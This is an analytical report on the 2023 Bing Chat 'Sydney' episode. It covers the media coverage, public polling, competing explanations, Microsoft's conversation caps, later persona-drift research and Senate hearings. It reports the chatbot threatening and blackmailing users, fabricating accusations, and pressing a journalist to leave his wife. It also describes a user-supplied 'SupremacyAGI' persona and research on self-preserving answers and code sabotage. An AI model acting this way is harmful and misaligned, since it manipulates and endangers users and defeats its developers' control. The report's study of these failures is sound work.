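The dates of the stories are a better, though rough, measure of attention to the chatbot's behaviour. Coverage outside the technology press began on 14 February and was heaviest from 16 to 18 February. The following week brought interviews, commentary and the story about India. NPR was still explaining the episode on 27 February, in a broadcast that WFAE (2023) carried, and IT Brew ran its piece on 3 March. Coverage was intense for about ten days, and smaller stories continued for another week. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, which gave reporters a new subject.

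The name Sydney lasted much longer than the news coverage. A year later, in *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife*, Roose wrote that his column was "probably the most consequential thing I'll ever write", and gave "wall-to-wall news coverage" as one reason. He has a stake in the column's importance, but he also regretted part of its effect, because he thought companies had responded by making their chatbots too dull.

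### What users wanted

By Microsoft's own measure, users gave a thumbs up to 71% of the AI answers they rated, which TheWrap thought low for a search engine but good enough for Bing. The figure covers only rated answers, most of which were probably about ordinary subjects. It fits Microsoft's claim that bad conversations were a minority, but it is weak evidence of how people felt when they had one.

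Some users became attached to Sydney. *Microsoft “lobotomized” AI-powered Bing Chat, and its fans aren’t happy* (2023), an Ars Technica story, concluded from their reactions to Microsoft's limits that people can form powerful emotional bonds with a program that predicts the next word. Readers had also written in to say they could see other people's conversations, open secret Microsoft documents or help the chatbot break free, because they believed claims the chatbot had made up.

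People campaigned both for and against Sydney. A Change.org petition was titled "Unplug the Evil AI Right Now", while fans who missed the old character used the slogan "Free Sydney". Both campaigns were about what Microsoft should do with its product, and neither proposed legislation.

### What the polls measured

Several organisations polled Americans about AI in 2023, including Monmouth University, the Pew Research Center, YouGov, and Ipsos for Reuters. Their questions differed a good deal and are paraphrased below.

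| Pollster | Dates of survey | Adults | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 12–18 December 2022 | 11,004 | Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you more excited, more concerned, or equally both? | 38% more concerned, 15% more excited |
| Monmouth | 26–30 January 2023 | 805 | Would AI do more good or more harm to society? | 41% more harm, 9% more good, 46% about equal |
| Pew | 13–19 March 2023 | 10,701 | How much have you heard about ChatGPT? | 58% had heard of it, 42% had heard nothing |
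| YouGov | 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | How concerned are you that AI will cause the end of the human race? | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 9–15 May 2023 | 4,415 | Does AI pose risks to humanity? | 61% agreed, 22% disagreed |
| Pew | 31 July–6 August 2023 | 11,201 | Same as in December 2022 | 52% more concerned, 10% more excited |

None of these questions mentioned Bing or Sydney. Pew and Monmouth both published their winter results on 15 February, in the middle of the episode, but they had finished interviewing before Bing Chat launched, so the results were not a reaction to it. Monmouth also found that 55% of Americans worried that AI might one day threaten the human race's existence, up from 44% in 2015, an increase that Sydney also did not cause.

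Pew is the only pollster in the table that asked the same question before and after February 2023. The share of people who were more concerned than excited rose from 37% in November 2021 to 38% a year later, then to 52% in 2023, so something that year probably changed people's minds. The Sydney coverage may have been part of it. But more than seven months passed between the last two surveys, and in that time GPT-4 came out, ChatGPT spread into schools and offices, and prominent researchers and executives signed an open letter in March asking laboratories to pause the training of more powerful systems. In May the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak about the dangers, and Altman testified to the Senate. YouGov asked its question days after the open letter made the news, and Ipsos finished interviewing the day before Altman testified. Measuring Sydney's effect would require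 polls with the same wording taken just before and just after 16 February, or a question naming the chatbot.

In Pew's March survey, four weeks after the Times put Sydney on its front page, 42% of American adults had heard nothing at all about ChatGPT. Anyone could use ChatGPT, and it was far more famous than Bing Chat, which had a waiting list, so probably only a modest share of the public had strong views about Sydney. The coverage probably mattered more to people who already followed technology, and to politicians and their staff, than to the general public.

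Concern stayed high after 2023 but did not rise much further. When Pew repeated its question, 51% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in August 2024, and 50% were in June 2025. Americans therefore seem to have entered 2026 about as worried as they were in the summer after Sydney, and by then most had far more experience with chatbots than they did in February 2023.

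## Why it behaved this way and what Microsoft changed

### Microsoft's explanation

Microsoft published an explanation on 15 February, the day after Roose's conversation and the day before his column. In its review of the first week, the company wrote that the chatbot could become repetitive in sessions of 15 or more questions, and that users could provoke it into a tone the company had not intended. Microsoft suggested that very long sessions can confuse the model about which question it is answering, and that the model sometimes copies the tone of the person writing to it. The company added that this took "a lot of prompting", so most people would never see it.

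Both causes, long conversations and hostile messages, are plausible. A language model processes the whole conversation before each reply, so Microsoft's hidden instructions become a smaller part of that text as the conversation grows. Because the model learned from human writing, in which people often answer anger with anger, a hostile message makes a hostile reply more likely.

The explanation fits Roose's conversation well, since he first brought up the shadow self in his fifteenth message. It fits the AP's much shorter exchange poorly, and the user who wanted to see *Avatar* had given the chatbot no hostile tone to copy. gHacks' *More Chatting, More Learning* reports that Microsoft also admitted its testers had missed the problem because their sessions were not usually "long or intricate", presumably because they were using Bing for ordinary searches.

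If Microsoft was right, the problem called for a product update, such as shorter conversations, rather than legislation, and a limited public release was a reasonable way to find faults like this. Microsoft still held this position in May, when it called real-world testing "critical to our success".

### A part in a familiar story

Other people thought the chatbot was acting a part. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan et al., 2023) uses Bing Chat as an example. According to the paper, a model learns many character types and plots from its training text, and the chatbot plays whatever character the conversation so far implies, refining it as the conversation continues. The love triangle is a familiar plot, so if a user mentions a wife to a chatbot that has declared its love, the chatbot is likely to respond as a rejected lover. Stories about computers that turn on their makers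 are just as familiar, which would explain the chatbot's talk of stealing nuclear codes.

Roine, Refsum and Rettberg (2026) tested this idea in *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* through a close literary reading of Roose's transcript. They found that the chatbot's style changed after Roose had asked roughly four questions that assumed it had feelings. Later changes in the plot also followed his cues. For instance, when he wrote that its makers were probably scared it would become too powerful and betray them, it agreed and listed ways it could do harm.

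Their reading also explains why the chatbot stopped declaring its love only when Roose asked for help buying a rake. That request used the chatbot as a tool, while his other attempts to change the subject still treated it as someone with personal preferences.

This reading explains the chatbot's stubbornness less well. Roine and colleagues argue that chatbots keep people talking by affirming whatever they say, but this argument, like the comparison with improvised theatre, fits only the first hour. The role-play account can still explain the stubbornness, because a rejected lover does argue. But it doesn't explain why Bing Chat took on such roles so much more readily than ChatGPT, which users had been trying to provoke since November.

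On this view, users need a better understanding of what they are talking to. Shanahan and colleagues recommend the idea of role-play as an "antidote to anthropomorphism", and Roine and colleagues want people to learn a new kind of literacy. That is sensible advice, but it leaves out Microsoft's part in deciding how easily Roose's questions could change the character.

### Too little training

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, collected Bing Chat's worst conversations in a LessWrong post called *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*. He used "misaligned" to describe a system that behaves in ways its makers presumably did not want. His main conclusion was that the fine-tuning looked surprisingly bad, because several failures were new or worse than anything he had seen from ChatGPT.

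In the comments under Hubinger's post, the pseudonymous writer Gwern proposed an explanation for Sydney's behavior. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which engineers train a second model to predict which replies people will prefer, then adjust the chatbot so that its replies score well with that model. Gwern guessed that Microsoft had skipped this step and had instead hurriedly fine-tuned a GPT-4 model on sample dialogues and connected it to web search. The dialogues might have included small talk from Microsoft's older chatbots, which would account for the emoji and the bickering.

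Gwern's evidence that Microsoft had skipped RLHF was indirect. Parakhin had tweeted that OpenAI's model replaced an earlier one in an existing product. At the launch, Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's responsible-AI engineering for the new models, had described the training in a way that sounded to Gwern like learning from examples only. Then the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft early in 2023 about rushing, and had said that the model needed more training to reduce "inaccurate or bizarre responses". Gwern took this as proof, but the report did not specify the kind of training, so it proves only that OpenAI thought the model was undertrained.

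The comparison with ChatGPT is better evidence for the general idea, because OpenAI put GPT-4 into ChatGPT on 14 March and users did not report a comparable run of threats. Much of the difference must therefore come from what the companies did to the model afterwards, or from the instructions and search results they gave it.

Other commenters had simpler theories. One suggested that the trainers had deliberately given Bing Chat a different personality and chosen badly. Another wondered whether they had taught it to use emoji all the time, which made it write like people who do. Microsoft has never published enough about the training to rule out either theory.

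This diagnosis pointed more directly to a rule than any of the others. If a company releases an undertrained model against its partner's advice, the obvious remedy is to require a pre-release test by a body that can block the launch. The joint safety board was supposed to be that body, but Microsoft had already bypassed it in India.

### A warning about larger models

Hubinger also raised a "scary hypothesis" that the hostility might be harder to train out of larger models, in which case every later model would be worse. Microsoft had said that Bing's model was more powerful than ChatGPT. Hubinger cited a paper he had helped write from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. In Gwern's reading, the paper's largest models gave self-preserving answers about 60% of the time before any RLHF, compared with 50% by chance. The effect is small, and ChatGPT's good behaviour with GPT-4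 is evidence against the simple form of the hypothesis.

The commenters then argued about whether the threats meant anything. One wrote that a model that outputs "I'm thinking about ways to kill you" is not necessarily planning to kill anyone, any more than an actor reciting lines is. Others answered that this is reassuring only while the system can do nothing but write. If it can also send requests over the internet, it may continue the story by sending them. Engineers were also beginning to use language models to write plans for robots to carry out, so what a model wrote could quickly become an action. Another commenter would have bet against real intent, but pointed out that nobody had a principled way to tell whether a model was planning or making things up.

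One reader suggested telling Bing Chat that seeing a certain actor's name would put the user's life in danger, then discussing prompt injection, the subject that made it most hostile. The aim was to see whether it would use the name against the user. Another reader tried this about five times. The chatbot often became annoyed and ended the conversation, but it never wrote the name. These few improvised attempts prove little, but they suggest that its anger did not extend to using the name to harm the user.

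Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, took a middle position in *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?* He had no access to the chatbot and relied on what others posted. He thought it was probably "acting out a kind of story it's seen before", that Gwern's explanation was likely, and that the problem might be easy to fix. He was disturbed that outsiders had to guess why it behaved this way. Companies were spending huge sums to build systems whose character they discovered afterwards, and he worried that an easy fix might give "false reassurance". If he was right, governments needed rules for much more powerful future models rather than for Bing Chat.

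### What later research supports

Nobody outside Microsoft and OpenAI can examine the model that ran Bing Chat in February 2023. But researchers have since studied the same kind of failure in other models, and their results support some of these diagnoses better than others.

The most useful study is *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026). The researchers told three models whose internal workings are open to inspection to play 275 characters each, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost. They recorded the models' internal activity, the long lists of numbers a model computes for each word. The characters differed most in this activity along one line, with helpful professionals at one end and tricksters, ghosts and bards at the other. The ordinary assistant was close to the professional end. The researchers could therefore measure how far a model had moved from its normal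 character at any point in a conversation.

They then had another AI system play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 for each of four subjects. The models stayed near the assistant end when the subject was coding or writing. They drifted away from it when the user talked about emotional problems, as in therapy, or asked about AI and self-awareness, even though the user was not trying to trick them. In the messages that moved the models furthest, the user pressed them to reflect on themselves or describe their experience, or confided something painful. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and practical instructions kept the models in their ordinary character.

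Roose's conversation, from his question about the shadow self to his request for help buying a rake, follows this pattern closely. The tone is also similar. In one test, a model told a lonely simulated user, "I will be with you forever."

Microsoft was half right to blame long conversations. Lu and colleagues found that the user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in how far a reply was from the assistant's character, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. So what the user had just written mattered more than the model's previous reply, and a long conversation about spreadsheets should be safe. But length itself also affects how well a model follows its instructions. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarises a 2024 experiment in which a model drifted markedly from its assigned character within eight rounds. Lu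 and colleagues attribute that kind of drift to the model giving less and less weight to its system prompt.

The role-play account has held up best. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) built it into a general theory of chatbots. They propose that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. On this view, each training example is a clue to the assistant's character. For instance, a model trained to slip security flaws into code also starts expressing a wish to harm people, apparently because someone who sabotages code is more likely to want to hurt people.

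The theory also predicts that if Microsoft trained Bing Chat on quarrelsome small talk, the result would be a quarrelsome character. Nobody has tested this with Microsoft's data, so Gwern's account of the fine-tuning remains a guess. But the research supports his view that fine-tuning strongly shapes a model's character, though even careful fine-tuning has a weaker hold than people assumed. Lu and colleagues conclude that training steers models towards the assistant's character but "only loosely tethers them to it".

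Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the character accounts for all of a chatbot's behaviour or whether the model behind it might have aims of its own. Connor Leahy described the second possibility in 2023 when he compared the character to a mask. Nothing Sydney wrote requires that explanation, because everything it threatened already appears in stories about dangerous AI.

These studies have limits. Lu and colleagues used models much smaller than the leading commercial ones and simulated the users with an AI system. Several of the researchers work for Anthropic, which sells a chatbot and benefits if people think engineers can measure and correct such drift.

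### The cap on conversations

On 17 February, before the cause of the behaviour was settled, Microsoft limited each conversation to five turns and each user to 50 turns a day. After the fifth turn, users had to click a picture of a broom to clear the conversation and start again, "so the model won't get confused". Microsoft presented the limits as a response to feedback, while OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023) connected them to the journalists and researchers who had drawn emotional responses from the chatbot.

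Microsoft justified the five-turn limit by saying that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The second figure is weak support for the limit, because a conversation can run far past five turns without reaching 50 messages, and Microsoft did not give the share that fell in between. Under the new limits, Roose's 61 messages would have taken 13 conversations over two days, and the first would have ended well before he mentioned Jung.

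At about the same time, the chatbot stopped discussing itself. Ars Technica reported that it would no longer tell people how it felt. When users raised the subject, it replied that it preferred not to continue the conversation, then ended the session.

The limits did not stay low for long.

| Date in 2023 | Turns per conversation | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
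| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| By 4 March | 8 | 100 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| By 14 March | 15 | 150 |
| 25 March | 20 | 200 |
| Later in the year | 30 | 300 |

The first increase came after four days. In *The new Bing and Edge increasing limits on chat sessions*, Microsoft wrote that many users wanted longer conversations back and that it intended to restore them responsibly. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back* used the words "very slowly" to describe the increase of one turn. Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023) reports Parakhin's announcement of the next step, which stopped counting ordinary searches towards the limit.

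Microsoft also let users choose between three settings, called Creative, Balanced and Precise, so anyone who wanted a livelier chatbot had to select it. According to Microsoft's release notes, each reply now came with a turn counter and a small traffic light that showed how close the conversation was to its end.

Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session* (2023) reported that Microsoft raised the limit to eight turns in early March. gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns* explains that Microsoft had also started tagging the text it sent to the model, so that the model could better distinguish the user's words, the search results and its own earlier replies. The tags addressed the first of the two causes Microsoft had given, confusion about which question to answer. They would also have helped when a search brought up a hostile article about Sydney, because the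 model could treat the article as something to summarise.

Microsoft then raised the turn limit quickly. Mehdi announced ten turns on 8 March and credited "steady progress" by the engineers, in a tweet reprinted in Digital Trends' *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again* (2023). Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Sidebar In Stable Edge Browser & Bing Chat Limits Increase* (2023) reported 15 turns on 14 March, and Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023) reported that the limit rose to 20 on 25 March. Five weeks after the cap, users could again talk to Bing Chat for longer than Roose had before he asked about its shadow self.

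### Why a cap suppresses the behaviour without removing the cause

Capping sessions at five turns works because the model's own replies become part of the text it is continuing, so one strange reply makes another more likely. Ending the session discards that text before much strangeness can build up, and the next session starts with only the same hidden instructions.

Limiting the length of conversations leaves the model unchanged. Anyone who fed it Roose's first 30 messages would still get the kind of reply that Roose got. The refusals also block the subjects that led to trouble without changing what the model would have written about them. Short conversations can go wrong too, because a single message can move a model a long way from its normal character. Von Hagen got his threat by asking a few questions about himself, which a five-turn limit would have allowed.

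Lu and colleagues tried a repair that acts on the model's internal activity. They measured where each reply fell on their line from assistant to trickster and set a floor for that measure. At certain layers, they replaced the model's activity *h* with *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0), where *v* is the direction that points towards the assistant, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ measures how far the activity extends in that direction, and τ is the floor. The formula changes nothing when the measure is above the floor, and otherwise adds just enough to reach it. With this change, prompts that try to give the model a harmful character produced nearly 60% fewer harmful replies, and the models' scores on tests of ability did not fall. Lu and colleagues describe using the method in a commercial product as an open problem, and it was not available to Microsoft in 2023.

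Microsoft must have changed more than the length of conversations, because exchanges like the early ones did not return in anything like the same numbers when it raised the cap to 20 turns in late March. The tagging is one other change it made public. Brad Smith later gave senators a brief account of the repair, but the company has not published a full one. Reports of such exchanges may also have declined partly because reporters had GPT-4 to write about by then and less reason to provoke Bing.

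### Users who missed Sydney, and Bing's numbers

Many early users complained angrily on Reddit that Microsoft had "lobotomized" the chatbot, a word Ars Technica used in its headline. One compared the change to cutting off the legs of a toddler learning to walk. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* also describes a backlash on social media. These users had found the long, emotional conversations interesting, and they had little reason to keep using a search assistant that ended the discussion when they asked how it was.

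These users were a small part of the public but among the product's keenest, and Microsoft answered them within days. The only organised pressure from users was to loosen the limits. In its post on the first week, Microsoft had described people using the chatbot for "social entertainment" as a promising use that it had not fully foreseen.

Bing's business did not visibly suffer. A month after the launch, Microsoft's *The New Bing and Edge* announced that Bing had passed 100 million daily users. Microsoft attributed the figure mainly to years of steady growth, with "a little bit of a boost" from just over a million preview users of the chatbot, about 1% of the total. Mehdi added in the same announcement that people had sent more than 45 million chats and that daily use on mobile phones had risen sixfold.

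He also reported an average of about three chats per session. That average is weak evidence for the cap because most of the data came from weeks when sessions were already limited to five, six or eight turns, and people might have talked longer without a limit. On 4 May, less than three months after the front-page story, Microsoft ended the waiting list and opened the chatbot to everyone. The launch fell short of its larger aim, since Google kept the great majority of searches.

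### Later appearances

The best-known recurrence of Sydney-like behavior came in February 2024, a year after the first episode. Some users of Copilot, the renamed Bing Chat, found that if they called it "SupremacyAGI" and told it that the law required them to worship it, it would reply as an all-powerful machine that demanded obedience. The *'Bing Sydney AI' directory*, a bibliography of the affair on Gwern's website, lists a headline about a "godlike AGI". Microsoft called the trick an exploit and said it had added precautions. Because users supplied the character this time, the case is closer to pure role-play than the *Avatar* argument was, but it showed that a year of repairs had not stopped the product from playing such a role.

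Gwern thinks that training data gives Sydney a more lasting way to return than Bing's own searches do. Companies train new models on text from the web, which now contains thousands of articles, screenshots and jokes about Sydney, so a later model can learn the character as it learns about any famous person. About a year and a half after the episode, Gwern reported that users had met Sydney-like characters in Copilot and in Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, and suggested that these might come from the original conversations.

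Written descriptions of a chatbot can change how a model behaves when it plays that chatbot. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many sentences stating that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they later told the model that it was Pangolin, it answered in German, although they had never shown it an example. It is much less certain whether descriptions of Sydney caused the later cases, since a model could learn to threaten people from science fiction alone.

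In August 2024, Roose published an article about trying to repair his "tainted reputation" with chatbots, some of which had apparently picked up the story that he was the journalist who got Sydney into trouble.

### What other companies did

Roose believes that his column made other companies train their chatbots to be cautious and dull. Companies had reason to avoid a similar episode, but there is little evidence that they changed course because of it. ChatGPT was polite and bland before Bing Chat existed, and OpenAI had already chosen the training method that made it that way. Sydney more likely confirmed a choice that the leading companies had already made.

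One reader on LessWrong wondered in 2023 whether other chatbots flattered their users so much because their makers had trained them hard against this kind of hostility. That is at least a risk of training chatbots on people's preferences, because people tend to prefer replies that agree with them. VentureBeat's *New persona vectors from Anthropic* describes how OpenAI adjusted this part of its training in April 2025 and made its GPT-4o model excessively eager to please. A flattering chatbot causes less outrage than a hostile one, but it can do more harm because the user has no reason to end the conversation.

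Sydney's clearest influence is on research. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) opens with Sydney's threats and declarations of love, and with the period in 2025 when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself MechaHitler. It uses both examples to introduce a method for detecting such changes of character inside a model and controlling them. According to VentureBeat, the researchers add that "most language models are susceptible to in-context persona shifts", so they treat Sydney as an extreme case of something common. Marks and colleagues recommend that developers add examples of admirable AI characters to their models' training text, which now includes a large amount of writing about Sydney.

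## What lawmakers and regulators did

### Senator Bennet's letter

On 21 March 2023, Michael Bennet, a Democratic senator from Colorado, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Snap because he was worried that they were adding chatbots to products that children and teenagers use. His letter (Senator Bennet's office, 2023) gave three examples from Bing Chat. The chatbot had told Roose, the Times reporter, that it loved him and encouraged him to leave his wife. It had claimed to spy on Microsoft's developers through their webcams, and had abused a user. It had threatened a professor with blackmail, hacking and ruin.

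Bennet drew directly on press coverage, citing Roose's column, The Verge and TIME in his footnotes, but he left out some context. The user in The Verge's article had asked for a juicy story before the chatbot made up the one about the webcams, and Bennet seems to have merged that exchange with a separate argument in the same article. He also did not mention Microsoft's limits on conversations, which the company had by then raised from five turns to 15.

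More of the letter was about Snap's chatbot, My AI, than about Bing. A Washington Post reporter had posed as a 15-year-old whose parents wanted him to delete Snapchat, and My AI suggested ways to move the app to a device they didn't know about. It gave researchers posing as a 13-year-old girl advice on lying to her parents about a trip with a 31-year-old man. In another test, it explained how to hide a bruise before a visit from child protection officers. My AI was a stronger case than Bing because almost 60% of American teenagers used Snapchat, while the Bing testers whose identities are known were adults who had joined a waiting list.

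Bennet argued that children are more impressionable than adults and less able to tell fact from fiction. He added that 57% of teenage girls had felt persistently sad or hopeless in 2021, according to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Bennet implied that a chatbot that could unsettle an experienced technology columnist might do more harm to an unhappy 13-year-old, and Hawley said so outright in September.

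He asked the companies about safety features for younger users, any assessment before release of the harm to those users, audits of the models, the data young people typed in, and the number of staff working on safe deployment. The question about assessment before release mattered most for Bing Chat, because a full answer from Microsoft might have mentioned the test in India, which Microsoft and OpenAI's joint safety board had reportedly not approved.

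Bennet asked for answers by 28 April. A single senator can't compel a company to reply, since only a committee can issue a subpoena, and Bennet did not threaten one. Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public, with a waiting list, on the date of the letter, and Microsoft opened Bing Chat to everyone six days after the deadline.

### The hearing with Sam Altman

The Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held three hearings on AI between May and September 2023. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired the subcommittee, and Hawley was its senior Republican. Altman, Gary Marcus and Christina Montgomery of IBM testified at the first hearing, on 16 May. The committee's transcript shows that nobody named Bing Chat or Sydney in the opening statements or the first round of questions.

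Marcus came closest to discussing Sydney. He told the senators that OpenAI was now "largely beholden to Microsoft" and caught up in an "epic battle of search engines" that had pushed Google's parent company to neglect safety. His examples of harm, however, were an open-source chatbot that seemed to have encouraged a person's suicide and the advice to a supposed 13-year-old about the trip with a 31-year-old man, which Bennet had also cited. By May, more alarming examples were available than Sydney's unwanted declaration of love. Hawley cited Carl Jung, whose idea of the shadow self Roose had raised with Sydney, but only to make the general point that technology had outpaced morality.

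Altman testified that OpenAI had spent more than six months evaluating GPT-4 before releasing it, and said later in the hearing that it had "waited more than 6 months to deploy it" after training. That may well be accurate for OpenAI's own release in March, but Microsoft had given the same model to Bing's testers five weeks earlier and had reportedly tried it on users in India in 2022. Microsoft had announced that Bing's testers were using GPT-4, and Bennet had cited the announcement in a footnote, but no senator asked Altman how months of evaluation had failed to prevent Sydney.

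Most of the many ideas for regulation raised at the hearing would have suited Bing Chat badly. Altman proposed an agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke their licences. When Mazie Hirono, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked how this would work, he answered that the scheme was "not for what these models are capable of today". He meant it for artificial general intelligence, or systems about as capable as people across all kinds of tasks. Marcus wanted a safety review like the one for new medicines, and gave the example of a product introduced to 100 million people. Bing Chat probably had only tens of thousands of testers when it threatened Lazar and von Hagen.

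Montgomery argued for "precision regulation", with strict rules for dangerous uses of AI and lighter ones for the rest. Hirono objected that people can use the same tool to write a joke or to commit election fraud. Bing Chat illustrates her objection, because the same product advised Roose on rakes and told him that it loved him. Few regulators would have classed a search assistant as high-risk in advance.

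Two other suggestions would have come closer to addressing the Sydney episode. Marcus also wanted an agency that could monitor products after release and recall them. When Jon Ossoff, a Democrat from Georgia, pressed Altman to say which abilities should trigger regulation, Altman named a model that can "persuade, manipulate, influence a person's behavior". He was improvising and offered to send a more considered answer. Such a test would be hard to apply, since almost any fluent chatbot can persuade somebody of something, but it does address what worried Roose.

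Hawley preferred lawsuits to regulatory agencies, which he thought usually end up serving the companies they regulate. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked. Ossoff warned Altman that the subcommittee would look "very harshly" on technology that harmed children. Altman replied that OpenAI's users had to be at least 18, or 13 with a parent's permission. He admitted that children got around this rule, and said the company therefore refused some things it would allow if it knew only adults were using the product.

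### The July hearing

By the second hearing, on 25 July, the senators' attention had moved further from chatbots like Sydney. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Blumenthal began by saying the word he kept hearing from the public was "scary". He meant machines that escape human control, copy themselves or create viruses. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that within two to three years AI systems might help many more people carry out large biological attacks. Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, said human-level systems could be only a few years away.

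The third witness, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the argument most relevant to Sydney. Engineers used to give an AI system an objective, he said, and the danger was that they would specify the wrong one. Social media companies, for instance, set their software to maximise clicks, and it learned to do so by manipulating users. With language models, he said, "we don't even know what their objectives are". They learn by imitating people and "probably absorb all-too-human goals in the process".

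Russell named neither Bing nor Roose in this opening statement, but the second half of Roose's transcript clearly illustrates his point. The chatbot had learned from human writing, and it kept courting Roose after he said he was uncomfortable and wanted to change the subject. The example is weaker if the chatbot was only playing a character who wanted something, as the role-play researchers believe, though that difference may not matter much to the person talking to it.

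Russell also proposed that regulators recall a system from the market if it broke certain rules, with offences ranging "from defaming real individuals to helping terrorists build biological weapons". This rule would have fitted Bing Chat best, since the chatbot had told Matt O'Brien that it had evidence linking him to a murder. Microsoft would have had to withdraw the product rather than keep it running with shorter conversations. Russell expected developers to object that language models have no notion of truth and that preventing such statements is too hard, but he said this was "no excuse".

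A rule requiring companies to recall any chatbot that made up damaging claims about real people would have removed every chatbot on sale in 2023, because all of them sometimes did this. Russell might not have minded, since he wanted companies to develop provably safe systems. But the rule's breadth helps explain why it was harder to win support from senators who also kept promising not to stifle innovation.

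Amodei also said that it is hard to detect everything bad that a system can do "without first broadly deploying it to users, which is what creates the risk". Kevin Scott had made almost the same observation in February to defend Microsoft's public test, which had gone wrong. Amodei instead wanted the government to pay for better testing methods and to require outside experts to test new models before their release.

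### Hawley and Smith

The Senate's longest discussion of Bing Chat came on 12 September, seven months after the launch, when Brad Smith testified at the third hearing. Hawley began by asking whether children used it. Smith said they could if they were old enough, but he could not remember the minimum age. Hawley thought it was 13, and Smith accepted this. Smith said that Microsoft typically checked ages by asking a parent for permission, and that it followed the federal law on children's online privacy. Hawley had the impression that Bing Chat had no enforceable age check, and Smith promised to send him the details.

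In the second round, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, Hawley asked Smith to commit on the spot to a higher minimum age and a way of verifying it. Smith said his colleagues' one rule for him was not to make news without talking to them first. "But you're the boss," Hawley replied. Smith then argued that the right age depends on the use. He had recently been in South Korea, where the government was planning digital textbooks with an AI tutor for mathematics, coding and English. He thought a 14-year-old should be able to use such a tutor.

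Hawley answered that he was asking about Bing Chat, which had urged a Times writer to break up his marriage. Smith said he didn't want Bing Chat to break up anybody's marriage. John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, said "there might be some exceptions", and people laughed. Hawley then asked what the chatbot would say to a 13-year-old if it could tell an adult that his wife did not love him.

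Smith's reply was the fullest account of the episode that a Microsoft executive gave to Congress that year. He said a journalist had spent two hours on Valentine's Day "ignoring his wife" and trying to break the system, and had succeeded. He said Microsoft had not envisioned that use, and "the next day we had fixed it".

Several parts of this are open to question. Roose did set out to test the chatbot's limits, and the conversation did last two hours. But he spent much of the second hour trying to get it to stop talking about love, which someone trying to break a system wouldn't do. He had also told it that he and his wife had just had dinner together. Microsoft may not have expected anybody to talk to a search engine for two hours. However, users had been posting the chatbot's hostile replies for days, and Ars Technica had published a story about them that same day, so Roose's conversation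 was not the first sign of trouble.

The cap came three days after the conversation, so Smith's "the next day" is accurate only if he meant the day after the column. "Fixed" also overstates the change, since Microsoft began to relax the cap four days later.

Smith's defence also relied on the idea that "there are no bad AI systems, only bad AI users". About an hour earlier, another witness, the Boston University law professor Woodrow Hartzog, had told the senators not to accept it. He wanted them to regulate how companies design their systems, borrowing from the law that makes manufacturers liable for defective products. Under that approach, the purpose of Roose's questions would matter less than whether Microsoft could reasonably have built a chatbot that did not answer them as Sydney did, and ChatGPT is some evidence that it could have.

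Hawley objected to another part of Smith's defence, that Microsoft could increasingly "learn from the experience of real people". He took this to mean that some people would have to suffer the failures first. "I don't want 13-year-olds to be your guinea pig," he said. He argued that the companies had already run that experiment with social media and had got rich while children became depressed. Smith agreed that nobody should be a guinea pig, but insisted that technology "does require real users". He said that, unlike with social media, Microsoft was fixing problems "in hours and days".

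Smith's point about speed has some support, since the cap arrived within a week of the first notorious screenshots and the worst conversations mostly stopped. Deepa Gupta's complaint is evidence against it, because the company had not learned from it, and feedback from real users helps only if somebody reads it. Hawley was also right that promising to fix problems quickly does little for a child who has already had one of these conversations.

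Hawley's argument was weaker when he asked Microsoft to keep everyone under 18 off its chatbots. Smith replied that this would cut off an eighth grader who wanted help with algebra. "It wasn't algebra or math that your chatbot was recommending," said Hawley, holding up a document. Neither man suggested the obvious compromise of letting children use a narrow tutor while keeping open-ended chatbots for adults. Smith's example supported this, since he was describing a textbook in Korea while Hawley was asking about a search engine in Missouri.

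In the same exchange, Hawley asked why parents should trust Microsoft. Smith said that he was not asking for trust, and added, "That's why you have a licensing obligation." When Hawley pointed out that no such obligation existed, Smith explained that he meant the one in the senators' own proposal. He endorsed a government licence for advanced models, comparing it to the certificate an airliner needs before it can carry passengers.

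Smith assured Hawley that if the journalist tried the same thing again, "it will not happen". He offered to discuss age but made no commitment on it. The hearing then moved on to royalties for photographers.

### What became of the federal proposals

Four federal measures on AI came out of this period. Two were congressional proposals and two were the work of the White House.

| Measure | Date | Main content | Outcome |
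|---|---|---|---|
| No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act | June 2023 | Would have removed a legal shield for companies whose AI generates harmful content | Senator Ted Cruz blocked a quick vote in December 2023, and the bill expired with that Congress |
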